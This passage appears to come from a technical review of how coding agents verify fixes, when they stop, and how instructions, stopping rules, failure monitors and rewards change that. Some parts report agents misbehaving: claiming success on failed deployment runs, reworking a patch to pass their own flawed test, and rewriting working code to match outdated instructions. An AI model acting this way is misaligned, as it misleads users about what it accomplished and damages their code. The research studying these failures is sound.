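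Cim and colleagues also found that, among runs that reached a correct patch at some point, the first source-code edit was already correct in 38% to 82%, depending on the model and benchmark. For Qwen3-Coder on Multilingual the figure is 66%, but only about 24% of its runs ever reached a correct patch, so its first edit was correct in about 16% of all runs.

### What agents did with the extra steps

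After writing the fix, agents spent 48% to 63% of their remaining steps on verification, such as running tests, writing new checks and building the project. They spent another 15% to 29% reading files, searching and looking over the changes. Further source-code edits took only 2% to 6%, except for the model Seed-OSS-36B on SWE-Bench Pro, where they took 19%. These categories don't separate the first test of a fix from the fifth, so they don't measure how much of the verification was repetition.

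Most runs that reached a correct patch kept it to the end (61% to 96%). In 3% to 31%, the agent broke the patch and then repaired it. In the remaining 1% to 8%, it broke the patch and submitted the broken version. Kim and colleagues resubmitted the five patches in their study that had matched the reference before the agent overwrote them, and all five passed. But they had found those patches by comparing them with the reference, which an agent can't do.

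### Why hindsight overstates the waste

Termination lag starts when the agent writes a correct patch, but the agent can't tell that the patch is correct because it has no access to the hidden tests. It has to check the patch just as it would check a wrong one, so some of the lag is the checking needed to find out whether the patch is correct.

The definition also guarantees that work after the fix looks useless, because a patch that already passes the hidden tests can't score any higher. When the same kind of check exposes a wrong patch and leads to a repair, it counts as work before the fix. That work can be valuable. If Laguna-XS.2 had submitted its first edit on every Multilingual task, it would have resolved about 25% of them instead of 48%.

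Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, measured from an earlier point, the first complete solution, whether or not it was correct. They replayed the runs of ten agents on Terminal-Bench up to that point and scored the result. Between the first complete solution and the end of the run, the success rate rose by an average of 25.4 percentage points.

The agents' own checks were more reliable when they found an error than when they found none. Solutions that failed a check were wrong 92.7% of the time, but those that passed were correct only 51.5% of the time, because many of the first solutions were wrong and the checks missed 39% of those. The agents repaired about half of the errors they detected.

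More checking of the same kind may not help. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (Mohsin, Kim et al., 2026), an agent repeatedly verified its own patches on Verified, and 78% to 85% of these passes left the code unchanged. The agent resolved 36.8% of the tasks in 189,371 steps, while a single attempt without repeated verification resolved 37.8% in 41,332 steps. If an agent misreads a bug report, its tests can contain the same mistake, and rerunning them won't reveal it.

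A more informative check is to run the test on the code both with and without the patch. A test that passes both times doesn't show whether the patch fixed the bug. Mohsin and colleagues built a search procedure around this comparison. It resolved 52.8% of the tasks, while making eight separate attempts resolved 46.8% and took about twice as many steps. The procedure also varied where and how the agent tried to fix the bug, so the better check may explain only part of the gain.

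A fix can pass the hidden tests and still be incomplete. When OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro, human reviewers thought the tests for 9.4% of its tasks covered too little to catch such fixes. On those tasks, the measured lag could include the steps the agent takes to complete the fix.

Project maintainers also look at more than test results. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects in Verified reviewed 296 agent-written pull requests (proposed code changes). They would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests, even after an adjustment for the original human fixes they also rejected. Their reasons included poor code quality and damage to other code. Tidying a patch after it passes can therefore be useful work that the benchmark doesn't reward. But the maintainers reviewed final patches, so whatever the agents did after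 writing the fix was often not enough.

### Judging a stopping rule without new runs

A practical stopping rule can use only what the agent has observed so far. Yang, Xue and colleagues tested such rules in *Done, But Still Working* (2026), using about 6,000 runs by eight open models on tasks from Verified. For most runs, they replayed the recorded commands in a sandbox, without calling the model, and saved the patch after each command. For newer runs, they saved the patches as the agent worked. They then scored each patch with the hidden tests and calculated the run's cost up to that point.

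Recorded runs are enough to test a rule that only ends a run, because the agent receives the same inputs and takes the same steps until the rule stops it. The patch and cost recorded at that point are therefore the ones the rule would have produced. The same is true of a rule that lets the run finish and then submits an earlier patch. Recorded runs aren't enough to test a new prompt or a plan from another model, as in PAUSE, because these change what the agent does next.

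The argument assumes that the record is accurate. The final patch matched the original in 4,009 of 4,012 runs, which supports this assumption, but an intermediate state could still have differed.

Comparing a run with a shortened version of itself also removes most of the random variation between runs. For one rule, Yang and colleagues calculated that detecting a change of two percentage points in the resolution rate would take 56 tasks with recorded runs but 1,184 with separate new runs, which is more tasks than Verified contains.

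### Stopping after one pass or two

The two main rules watch for self-tests that use the repository's own tests:

- **First pass** submits the patch the first time these tests pass after the agent has changed the code.
- **Twice passed** submits it once the tests have passed twice on the same patch.

In the shop, the agent corrects the sales report and the report tests pass. Under first pass, it submits the patch at that point. Under twice passed, it continues working and submits the patch once the billing tests pass too. If it edits the code between the two test runs, twice passed requires another pass on the new version before it submits.

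Repeating an identical test usually adds little evidence that the patch is correct. But a second passing run on the same patch does show that the agent kept working and found nothing to change.

In mini-SWE-agent, the study's main model, Qwen3.6-27B, ran 18 more commands after its first pass. Those commands accounted for 42% of the cost of the runs, and in 80% to 87% of the runs the model then submitted the patch it already had. In SWE-agent, 66% of the cost came after the first pass.

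A passing self-test did not reliably show that the patch was correct, since the hidden tests failed in about 30% of the runs where a rule stopped the agent. But stopping on a wrong patch loses nothing if the agent would never have repaired it. Among mini-SWE-agent runs with a passing self-test, the patch was wrong at that point in 25% to 34%, and the agent later corrected it in only 2% to 6%.

### Where stopping early loses fixes

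Yang and colleagues break the loss into three factors:

lost resolution = *r* × *u* × *δ*

Here *r* is the share of runs in which the rule fires, and *u* is the share of those runs in which the agent would have later changed its patch. The last factor, *δ*, is the net repair per change. It is the number of wrong patches the later changes would have repaired, minus the number of correct patches they would have broken, all divided by the number of runs with a changed patch.

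For the twice-passed rule in SWE-agent, the loss is about 0.88 × 0.40 × 0.08 = 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points. Out of 1,000 runs, the rule would stop 880. The agent would have changed its patch in 352 of these, repairing about 28 more patches than it broke. The rule therefore loses about 28 tasks, but it saved 54.2% of the cost.

Stopping at the first pass loses more tasks because it ends the run sooner. In 386 SWE-agent runs, the work after the first pass repaired 24 patches and broke 3. Skipping that work would have saved 59.9% but lost a net 21 tasks, or 5.4 percentage points.

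The same model lost only 0.3 points under the twice-passed rule in mini-SWE-agent. Later changes were about as useful there as in SWE-agent, with a net repair of 0.07 per change, but the agent would have changed its patch in only 10% of the stopped runs. SWE-agent produced many more later changes, perhaps partly because it asks the model to review its work before submitting, but the study didn't test this.

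Stopping early helped DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Its net repair was −0.18, meaning its later changes broke more patches than they repaired. The "Twice passed" stopping rule cut cost by 13.5% and raised the resolution rate by 0.9 points.

The rules rarely applied to some models. Qwen3-Coder usually checked its fixes with its own scripts instead of the repository's tests, and the twice-passed rule never fired in 230 runs. Yet Cim and colleagues found that in the same scaffold, a median of 37% of this model's steps in solved runs came after the first correct patch. A rule based only on the repository's tests would miss these later steps.

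Counting scripts as self-tests is risky, because a script can finish without an error and still provide little evidence that the fix works. When Yang and colleagues tried it, Qwen3.6-27B lost 8.7 points under first pass and 5.7 under twice passed. Gemma-4-26B-A4B, however, gained 2.2 points under first pass and its cost fell by 12.2%, because many of its runs would otherwise have reached a step or context limit.

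A developer can measure *r* and *u* in an agent's ordinary runs, but needs a reliable measure of correctness to find *δ*. Yang and colleagues tried using *δ* from other agents to predict a new agent's loss. The predictions were not significantly better than those of simpler methods, and for DeepSeek-V4-Flash they had the wrong sign.

The best number of passes to wait for also depends on how much a resolved task is worth. In SWE-agent, waiting for four passes on the same patch still cut the cost by 32% to 35% and lost at most 0.6 points. Waiting for another pass used the equivalent of 0.8 to 8.4 million input tokens for each extra task resolved.

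### The preregistered replication

Yang and colleagues designed their rules on 712 runs, then recorded the criteria for success in a dated internal log, not a public registry, before testing the rules on other runs. To succeed, a rule had to cut cost by at least 10% and lower the resolution rate by no more than two percentage points, with the whole 95% confidence interval meeting the limit in each case.

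In the replication, which used 386 new runs of Qwen3.6-27B in mini-SWE-agent, the "twice passed" stopping rule cut cost by 22.8% and lowered quality by 1.0 points. It met the cost criterion but not the quality criterion, because the confidence interval included losses of more than two points. The result leaves open whether stopping keeps quality about the same or seriously lowers it. Because the replication reused tasks from earlier tests, it is better evidence about repeated runs than about unfamiliar tasks.

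An earlier analysis of the same runs had found no loss, and the rule had passed on quality. That analysis missed changes that agents had staged for the next Git commit, so some finished patches looked empty and running to the end seemed less successful than it was. Correcting the error moved the estimate from 0.0 to −1.0 points, and the rule no longer passed on quality.

A simple cap on run length, which ignores whether the agent has a working patch, did much worse. Yang and colleagues tested a cap that ended each run at the 75th percentile of the agent's usual length. Under the earlier scoring, it saved 13% to 21% of the cost and lost 8 to 16 points. When the agent could submit its current patch at the cap, the cap still lost up to 4.3 points.

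### Telling the agent to stop, or asking whether it is done

*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) quotes this advice from mini-SWE-agent's default instructions: "Test edge cases to ensure your fix is robust." Models respond to it very differently. GPT-5.2 wrote new test files for 2.4% of the tasks and resolved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them for 97.6% and resolved 63.4%.

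Yang and colleagues replaced this advice with an instruction to submit as soon as the fix worked and the relevant tests passed. Qwen3.6-27B's costs fell by only 8.4%, and its runs were about one step shorter. Applying an external stopping rule to these new runs would have saved another 36%.

The researchers also asked the agent, at its first passing self-test, whether it wanted to submit. In 439 cases, it agreed only 6% to 7% of the time. It mostly ignored the question and ran its next check. When it chose to continue, its patch already passed the hidden tests in 61% to 72% of cases. Some doubt was justified because the other patches failed, but the agent's further work seldom repaired them.

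A separate judge, the same model in a fresh conversation, was also too cautious. It was given only the issue, the patch and the passing test, and it marked 160 of the 272 already correct patches as needing more work. Stopping when the judge approved saved 14.0% of the cost and lost 0.5 points. On the same runs, stopping after two passes saved 20.8% for the same loss.

### Training the agent to follow the rule

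Training the agent to stop worked much better than asking it to. Yang and colleagues took Qwen3.6-27B's own runs on 115 tasks and cut them where the tests had passed twice on the same patch. This produced 215 stop examples, each pairing the record up to that point with a reply that submitted the patch. Another 896 examples paired the record up to an earlier point with the agent's actual next step, to preserve its normal behaviour. The labels came from the agent's own test results, so training didn't use the hidden tests.

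The researchers then ran six versions of the model, each trained with a different random seed, on 256 other tasks, with no external rule to stop them. The cost fell by an average of 30.0%, with savings ranging from 28% to 33%. The resolution rate fell by an average of 1.2 points, with changes ranging from a loss of 3.1 points to a gain of 1.2. The average result again did not rule out a loss of more than two points.

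Most of the loss came from unfamiliar repositories. The average loss was 0.3 points on 178 tasks from Django and SymPy, the two projects that supplied the training tasks, and 3.3 points on 78 tasks from seven other projects. The trained model also submitted more often without any passing self-test, so it had learned to stop more readily in general as well as to follow the rule.

The results depended heavily on where the stop examples were placed. In comparisons that used the earlier scoring, a model trained on the same runs without any stop examples saved nothing. A model trained to stop at random points stopped so early that it resolved only 2.2% of the tasks. A model trained on examples that stopped at realistic times, but not at a passing test, had a resolve rate 14.6 percentage points lower than the model trained on the rule.

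Training can't correct a rule that stops too early. In SWE-agent, where the "twice passed" rule had already lost fixes, the trained model saved 56.9% of the cost but lost 3.2 points on the 78 tasks. The researchers also trained a model to stop at the first passing self-test where the patch passed the hidden tests, and it lost 4.5 points. It couldn't learn to recognise these better stopping points because the record it sees often doesn't show whether a patch is correct.

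*EET* (Guo, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tries to give the agent better evidence by retrieving a summary of a similar issue it has already solved. The agent rates its confidence after each edit or test, and the run ends if the rating is high enough. Across three scaffolds and two models, this cut costs by 19% to 55%, and the resolution rate never fell by more than 0.2 points.

The summaries may have contributed as much to the savings as the early stopping. With GPT-5-mini in mini-SWE-agent, the cost fell by 19.4%, but the number of model calls fell by only 7.9%. The 55% saving came from Agentless, a scaffold that writes several candidate patches and picks one, where EET saved money by producing fewer candidates. Because EET changes the agent's prompt, recorded runs can't separate these effects.

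### Ending runs that are going to fail

Abandoning runs that never reach a correct patch would also save a lot. With perfect hindsight, Yang and colleagues could have cut Qwen3.6-27B's costs in mini-SWE-agent by 75%. Stopping successful runs at their first correct patch would have accounted for 39 percentage points of that cut, and abandoning the unsuccessful runs at the start for the other 36.

*StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trained small models to recognise failing runs from the agent's three latest actions and their results. The monitor checks the run at step 5 and every three steps after that, and ends it if the predicted risk of failure exceeds a threshold. The researchers set the threshold so that the monitor would stop at most 5% of a separate set of successful runs.

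| Benchmark and agent's model | Successful runs kept | Change in cost per resolved task |
|---|---|---|
| Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.0% | −4.5% |
| Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0% | +0.2% |
| Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna | 72.2% | −24.2% |
| Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | −30.6% |

On Verified, the monitor was safe mainly because it rarely acted. It caught 5% of GPT-5.6 Luna's failures and none of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. On Pro it saved much more, but with GPT-5.6 Luna it also ended more than a quarter of the runs that would have succeeded, against a target of 5%. Cost per resolved task can fall even when the agent resolves fewer tasks, so a developer who needs those fixes might decide not to use the monitor.

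Monitoring can also cost more than it saves. Claude Opus 5 predicted failure best of the judges tested, but using it to monitor Claude Sonnet 4.6 on Verified raised the cost per resolved task by 34.7%.

### Agents that stop too soon

Agents can also stop early. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) covers open-ended tasks, on which an agent can keep improving its result. On one set of these tasks, AutoLab, the agent ended 65.6% of the runs itself, after using a median of 32% of its budget. When the same model repeated a task, it was more likely to stop in runs where it had improved its result more recently. The agents seemed to stop because they had delivered something, even when they might still have been making progress.

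*DeployBench* (2026) tested whether agents could get software from research papers running. Of 181 failed runs, the agent ended 102 itself, and in 60 of those it reported success. GPT-5.3-Codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro accounted for 32 of the 102, and they ran a meaningful check in all 32. But they had tested the wrong thing, used an easier test than the benchmark's, or missed a requirement. Repeating the same check would probably not have exposed any of these mistakes.

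## Telling an agent how much to investigate

When an agent edits too early or checks for too long, the easiest remedy to try is a written instruction. Such instructions had very different effects in earlier experiments. Yang and colleagues told an agent to submit as soon as its fix worked, which cut costs by only 8.4%. Gloaguen and colleagues greatly reduced needless edits by telling agents to change nothing if the bug was gone.

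### What the makers advise

According to Anthropic's *A Field Guide to Claude Fable*, Claude follows overly specific instructions even when a change of course would be better, and it fills the gaps in overly vague ones with assumptions based on common industry practice.

In the shop, "extend `month_range` by a day" is too specific, because the agent may make that change even after reading the billing code. "Fix the reports" is too vague, because the agent has to guess what is wrong. A better request is "The sales report leaves out orders from the last day of the month. Billing must stay as it is." This states the result the developer wants and leaves the agent to find the cause.

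The right instructions also depend on the model. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* gives advice for individual models before general techniques. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt (the standing instructions that the scaffold sends to the model) for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. It found no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. The deleted text may still have affected things that those evaluations didn't measure, such as needless edits.

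Developers can also change the effort setting. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists five levels, from "low" to "max". According to the third-party notes in *prompting claude fable 5*, Anthropic advises using "high" by default for Claude Fable 5, "xhigh" for work that demands the most ability, and "medium" or "low" for routine work.

This advice comes from the models' makers. When Sun and colleagues tested other models, higher effort led to more verification but not always to more resolved tasks.

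### A plan with four phases

Many scaffolds include a plan in their standing instructions. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, tested how closely agents follow one and whether it helps. They used SWE-agent, whose standard plan has four phases:

1. **Navigate:** find and read the relevant files.
2. **Reproduce:** write and run a new test that fails because of the bug.
3. **Patch:** edit the product's code.
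4. **Validate:** run the reproduction test again and write further tests.

Four models (GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small) attempted 497 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 31 from SWE-Bench Pro. Each model tried every task three times with the standard plan and once with each of seven variations, for a total of 21,120 runs.

A program assigned each action to a phase and gave the run three scores:

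- coverage = planned phases that the agent performed / planned phases
- order = the largest number of planned phases that first appear in the right order / planned phases
- fidelity = planned phases / all phases that were either in the plan or in the run.

Overall compliance is the cube root of the product of coverage, order and fidelity. Suppose the shop's agent reads the code, edits the sales report, runs the repository's existing tests and submits. It has performed two of the four planned phases in the right order, so its coverage and order are both 0.5. The plan asks only for new tests, so running the existing ones counts as an extra phase and fidelity is 4/5, or 0.8. Compliance is then (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8)^(1/3), or about 0.58.

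If the agent had skipped the existing tests, its compliance would have risen to 0.63, even though running them was sensible. Compliance is therefore a poor measure of how well an agent investigates. It also doesn't depend on which files the agent reads, so an hour spent reading page layout files counts as navigation.

With the standard plan, Devstral-small usually performed all four phases in order and often also ran existing tests. GPT-5 mini tended to skip reproduction on easy tasks and follow the plan more closely on hard ones. The DeepSeek models often skipped or reordered phases. Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1 followed the plan significantly more closely in runs that resolved the task than in runs that didn't, while the other two models showed no significant difference. Task difficulty could explain some of these differences.

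### Removing, adding and moving phases

Changing the plan gives better evidence of its effect, because the model and tasks stay the same.

| Change to the standard plan | Effect on behaviour | Effect on tasks resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the whole plan | GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small kept much of the sequence; the DeepSeek models mostly read and then patched | Fell for all four models, most for DeepSeek-R1 |
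| Remove reproduction | GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small still reproduced some bugs, but less consistently than with no plan | Fell for all four |
| Remove validation | Some runs still validated | Fell sharply for GPT-5 mini, slightly for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Add existing tests at the start and end | DeepSeek-V3 spent more effort on test set-up and irrelevant output | Fell slightly for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, more for DeepSeek-V3 |
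| Add a summary of the changes at the end | Little change in three models | Little change, except a large fall for DeepSeek-R1 |
| Patch before reproducing | DeepSeek-V3 often complied; Devstral-small still reproduced first | Fell moderately for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small |
| Repeat the plan every five steps | Compliance rose for DeepSeek-V3 and stayed similar for the others | Rose for all four |

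Liu and colleagues conclude that an incomplete plan does more harm than no plan. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small did only slightly worse with no plan, but notably worse with a plan that left out only the reproduction step. With no plan, they fell back on a sequence of steps they had probably learned in training. They may have treated a plan without reproduction as an instruction to skip that step.

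DeepSeek-R1's results are weaker evidence for this conclusion. When the plan left out reproduction, the model wrote tool calls in the wrong format in 349 runs. It did so in 413 runs when the only change was a request for a final summary. Asking for a summary doesn't remove any investigation, so much of the model's drop in performance probably came from its sensitivity to prompt changes.

Requiring a reproduction can also cause failures. With no plan, each model resolved between 11 and 34 tasks that it had failed with the standard plan. Most of these differences were probably due to chance, and only 4 to 16 tasks per model remained after the researchers excluded those with inconsistent results. In the runs they inspected, the model following the plan wrote an incorrect reproduction test and repeatedly changed its patch to pass the test. Without the plan, it skipped the test and wrote a correct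 patch, although it may have memorised the fix.

Random variation was large throughout. DeepSeek-R1's result changed at least once across three identical runs on 210 of the 497 Verified tasks, and GPT-5 mini's on 96. Moving the patch before reproduction raised the number of tasks DeepSeek-V3 solved from 191 to 196, but the gain disappeared among tasks with consistent results.

Repeating the plan was the most successful change, and it still helped on the consistent tasks. Compliance rose in only one model, so the reminders may have helped mainly by bringing the agent back to the original bug. Liu and colleagues found that the reminders kept agents from drifting into unrelated directories. All four models are fairly old, and Anthropic's shorter system prompt suggests that newer ones may need fewer standing instructions.

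### Instructions aimed at wasteful habits

A plan tells an agent which kinds of work to do, but not when it is repeating itself. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, looked for repetition in 1,200 runs on 300 tasks from Verified. They used Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and mini-SWE-agent with Sonnet 4.6, MiniMax-M3 and Qwen-3.5 Plus. They found three common habits:

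- reading code that an earlier read had already returned in full
- writing a new script almost identical to an earlier one
- rerunning the same tests without changing the patch.

At least one of these habits appeared in 79% to 98% of the tasks, depending on the agent, and together they accounted for 6.9% to 22.8% of the cost. In one run, Claude Code ran the same test eight times without changing the patch and kept getting the same module error.

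Some of this repetition has a reason. Claude Code's main agent explores code partly through subagents, which are separate model calls. About half of its repeated reads happened after a subagent had read the code and returned only a summary. The main agent had never seen the code itself, so it may have needed to read it. In mini-SWE-agent, some edits made through shell commands gave little feedback, so the agent reread the file to check whether they had worked.

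The researchers turned their findings into seven general principles and added them to the system prompt. The agent had to state a specific hypothesis before searching, reuse what it had already read, and justify any rereading. It also had to revise existing scripts instead of writing similar ones, learn how the project's tests work, and save the test output. It could rerun tests only if the code had changed or new evidence called for it, and it had to break out of unproductive loops.

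They tested these principles on 200 other Verified tasks and 100 Pro tasks. The table shows the results for three of the four agents.

| Agent and benchmark | Cost | Resolution rate, in points | Repeated reads | Repeated tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6, Verified | −13.9% | −1.5 | −64.9% | −4.8% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6, Pro | −1.5% | −2.3 | −59.8% | +45.7% |
| mini-SWE-agent, Sonnet 4.6, Verified | −41.7% | +0.5 | −51.5% | −38.6% |
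| mini-SWE-agent, Sonnet 4.6, Pro | −33.0% | 0.0 | −43.6% | −23.3% |
| mini-SWE-agent, MiniMax-M3, Verified | −16.0% | −2.2 | −24.8% | −30.1% |
| mini-SWE-agent, MiniMax-M3, Pro | −7.9% | +2.0 | −8.4% | −5.2% |

The researchers estimated the normal variation from repeated runs. By that standard, the savings were clear in every row except Claude Code on Pro, and the only clear change in resolution rate was Claude Code's 1.5-point drop on Verified. For Qwen-3.5 Plus on Pro, cost rose 3.6%, within the normal variation.

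With Sonnet 4.6 in mini-SWE-agent, the cost on Verified fell by 41.7%, although the three habits had accounted for only about 21% of the cost in the first set of runs. Part of the extra saving came from later calls to the model, which no longer included the output of the avoided steps. The principles may also have shortened other kinds of work. Because the researchers tested all seven principles together, we can't tell which ones mattered.

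The same model saved much less in Claude Code, which already had better editing tools and its own instructions against some of these habits, including one never to create files unless "absolutely necessary". The model wrote near-duplicate scripts 0.43 times per task in Claude Code, compared with 2.54 in mini-SWE-agent.

Cutting repetition doesn't always save money. Hu and colleagues also gave Claude Code a search tool called CodeGraph, which finds code by its structure. On Pro, repeated reads fell by 75.7%, but the cost rose by 12.2%. Each CodeGraph search returned much more text than an ordinary search, and the expensive main model took over exploration that a cheaper subagent had been doing.

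Hu and colleagues also had models write their own rules from earlier runs. Each agent got 23 to 41 detailed rules on problems such as shell quoting and file permissions, and these rules saved at most 22.3%. The researchers say the seven principles worked better because they are more general. But people, not models, wrote the principles, so better writing could also explain the difference.

The principles saved far more than Yang and colleagues' instruction to submit once the fix worked. The models differed, but the instructions also required different things of the agent. An agent can check its record to see whether the code has changed since the last test, but it often can't tell whether its fix is correct.

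### Requirements that arrive after coding starts

Even an agent that investigates the repository better won't find a requirement that exists only in the user's head. *The 2× Rework Tax* (2026) summarises a study in which Jiang, Cheng and colleagues examined 3,553 sessions from *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real users' work with coding agents. The researchers replayed the recorded edits to see what code existed when each new requirement arrived.

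In the five edits after a new requirement, agents deleted or replaced an average of 57.5 lines they had written earlier, compared with 29.4 after comparable edits in the same sessions with no new requirement. About three quarters of the discarded lines had survived at least three earlier edits. Stricter matching lowered the ratio between these averages from 1.96 to 1.66, with a confidence interval of 0.97 to 2.71, so the doubling is uncertain. The line counts are also too high, because reformatted code can look like deleted code.

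The study attributed 82.1% of the late requirements to the user's preferences and 16.0% to reactions to the agent's work. *The 2× Rework Tax* infers that users could almost always have stated their preferences at the start. A transcript can't establish that, because people often discover what they want during the work.

To test the effect of timing, Jiang and colleagues gave two agents 25 tasks and revealed one constraint either at the start or in a second round. In the second round, the agents changed an average of 9.3 lines when they got the constraint late and 0.1 when they had it from the start. The final code passed 92.9% of the tests with late disclosure and 95.0% with early disclosure. Early disclosure didn't always reduce total editing, though, as GPT-5.6 Sol changed 4.4 fewer lines across both rounds when the constraint came late.

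In another experiment, the agent was warned that a constraint would arrive in the next round but wasn't told what it was. The warning didn't measurably reduce rework (the difference was 0.16 lines, with a confidence interval from −0.56 to 1.06). It may still have a small benefit, but one close to the nine lines of rework in the first experiment seems unlikely.

The warning gave the agent nothing to investigate. If the shop's developer says only that another condition will follow, that condition could concern billing, page layout or the database. An instruction to ask about constraints before editing might work better, but it would also produce unnecessary questions, because the study detected late requirements in only 18% to 22% of the sessions that started without existing work.

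### Why a fixed instruction doesn't fit every task

The instructions with the clearest effects told the agent how to respond to something it could observe, such as a bug that was already gone or code that hadn't changed since the last test. Weinberger and Hozez's general instruction to think deeply mostly produced more reasoning text.

*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) gives a stronger example, from tests of Claude Code and Codex on projects whose instruction files conflicted with the existing code. The agents followed the code in about 4% of their choices, but in 91.4% after the researchers added one sentence. Without that sentence, Codex rewrote working code to match the outdated file in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of them. With it, Codex made no such rewrites.

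An instruction that always demands the same investigation works best when tasks need similar evidence. "Reproduce the bug first" suits the missing sales orders, because a short script can show the problem. It works much less well for a fault that appears once a month on a customer's machine. An agent that can't reproduce such a fault may write a misleading test.

A conditional instruction can adapt to these differences, but the agent has to recognise when the condition applies. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) audited nine features in seven projects. The agents themselves carried out almost all of the written controls. When the coordinating agent had to decide whether a control applied, it usually continued. A check on undeclared changes stopped the work in only two projects.

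The same workflow also produced too much checking. In three projects, reviews that the instructions didn't require used 75.3% of the reviewers' tokens. Six of these reviews followed a clean report and still found problems serious enough to block the work. The audit suggests having the surrounding software run the checks and enforce the stops, but didn't test this.

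## Training an agent to investigate enough and no more

Training can change an agent's habits directly. Yang and colleagues did this by fine-tuning a model on a stopping rule. Reinforcement learning could in principle go further and teach the agent to judge for itself how much to investigate. Whether it does depends on what the reward measures.

### What a reward for passing tests leaves out

The reward for agents that fix bugs usually comes from hidden tests. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 50 papers and recommends test results as the main reward for this work, with other signals used only as support.

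A common method runs the same task several times and compares the results. If *R* is 1 for a run that passes and 0 for one that fails, then

advantage of a run = *R* − average *R* of the other runs.

Training makes every action in a run more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose the shop's agent attempts the sales report bug 16 times and passes eight times. Each passing run has an advantage of 1 − 7/15, or about 0.53. In one of these runs, the agent read the billing program before editing anything. In another, it edited the first file it opened, which happened to be the right one. In a third, it fixed the report and then ran the same tests ten more times. Every action in all three runs gets the same advantage of 0.53.

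Over thousands of tasks, hasty edits fail more often than well-supported ones, so training somewhat favours gathering evidence first. But needless checking doesn't lower the reward unless the run hits a limit.

Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *SWE-MILE* that runs grew longer under this kind of reward. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on 1,952 Python tasks with GRPO, a standard method, rewarding the final result and penalising badly formatted tool calls. The share of issues it resolved on SWE-bench Verified rose from 53.6% to 58.2%, but the average run grew from 79.6 turns to 113.5. Some of the extra turns may have helped, but another reward in the same study produced more fixes with far fewer turns.

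### How a penalty for each step can favour guessing

The obvious remedy is to subtract a small amount from the reward for every step the agent takes. Suppose an agent can handle a bug in three ways. The last three columns show the average reward with different penalties.

| Approach | Steps | Chance of passing | No penalty | 0.01 per step | 0.04 per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess early | 5 | 60% | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
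| Investigate, then edit | 15 | 90% | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Investigate, edit and keep rechecking | 30 | 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 | −0.30 |

With no penalty per step, rechecking doesn't lower the agent's reward. A penalty of 0.01 makes the agent investigate and then stop, which is what the developer wants. At 0.04, guessing gets the highest reward. Guessing and investigating are tied at 0.03, because the penalty for the ten extra steps of investigation equals the 0.30 they add to the reward.

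A step penalty that suits one bug can be too high for another. Suppose that guessing early at a harder bug fixes it 10% of the time after 5 steps, and investigating thoroughly fixes it 40% of the time after 45. If a fix earns a reward of 1 and each step subtracts 0.01, guessing averages 0.05 and investigating averages −0.05. Training would teach the agent to guess, even though guessing is a quarter as likely to fix the bug. That would be reasonable if wrong patches did no harm and the extra chance of a fix wasn't worth 40 more steps.

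Even a sensible penalty may not teach an agent to adapt. Ding and colleagues found that their trained model still ran a test first, however large or small the penalty for testing was. A more precise method would identify which steps had helped.

### Stopping where the answer stops improving

In *JET*, Choi, Han and Lee (2026) did this for questions about a repository, such as how the testing tool tox finds the right version of Python. The agent searches and reads the code, then commits only once, by writing an answer. In one run, Qwen3-8B could have given a better answer after three tool calls than the one it gave after 26 more.

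JET turns recorded runs like this into training examples:

1. After every step of a run, the agent has to answer the question three times, using only what it has read so far.
2. A judge, GPT-6 Luna, scores each answer against a reference answer.
3. The "golden step" is the earliest step with the highest average score.
4. The researchers cut the run at that step. Another model writes a short message that names the code the agent has seen and states that it is enough. The best answer from that step follows.
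5. They fine-tune the agent on the shortened runs, giving the words of that message five times the normal weight.

If *S*ᵢ is the average score after step *i*, the golden step is

*i*\* = min {*i* : *S*ᵢ = max *S*}.

For example, if the averages after steps 0 to 5 are 18, 24, 35, 41, 41 and 39, the golden step is step 3.

Choi and colleagues applied the method to 400 of each agent's own runs, and separately to 1,000 runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet's runs had no separate reference answers, so they used its final answers instead. The table shows results on 260 new questions, with scores out of 50.

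| Training | Qwen3-8B score | Qwen3-8B tool calls | Ministral-3-8B score | Ministral-3-8B tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.88 | 18.10 | 35.84 | 14.71 |
| JET on the agent's own runs | 30.84 | 12.19 | 34.81 | 12.94 |
| Imitating Sonnet's full runs | 37.07 | 22.66 | 35.10 | 23.74 |
| JET on Sonnet's runs | 35.93 | 16.72 | 36.91 | 19.10 |

Developers often train small models to imitate the runs of a stronger one. Here, imitation made both models investigate much more, but only Qwen3-8B gave better answers. JET kept most of Qwen3-8B's improvement with 26% fewer tool calls than full imitation.

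On a second set of 720 questions, scored out of 100, stopping earlier lowered Qwen3-8B's score more. Full imitation raised its score from 36.50 to 52.79, but JET raised it only to 47.47, about two thirds of that gain. The largest loss was in completeness, which fell from 8.90 to 6.69 out of 20, so some of the reading that JET removed had been useful. Ministral did slightly better with JET than with full imitation on both sets, partly because the imitating version often hit the 30-step limit and sometimes failed to produce a valid answer.

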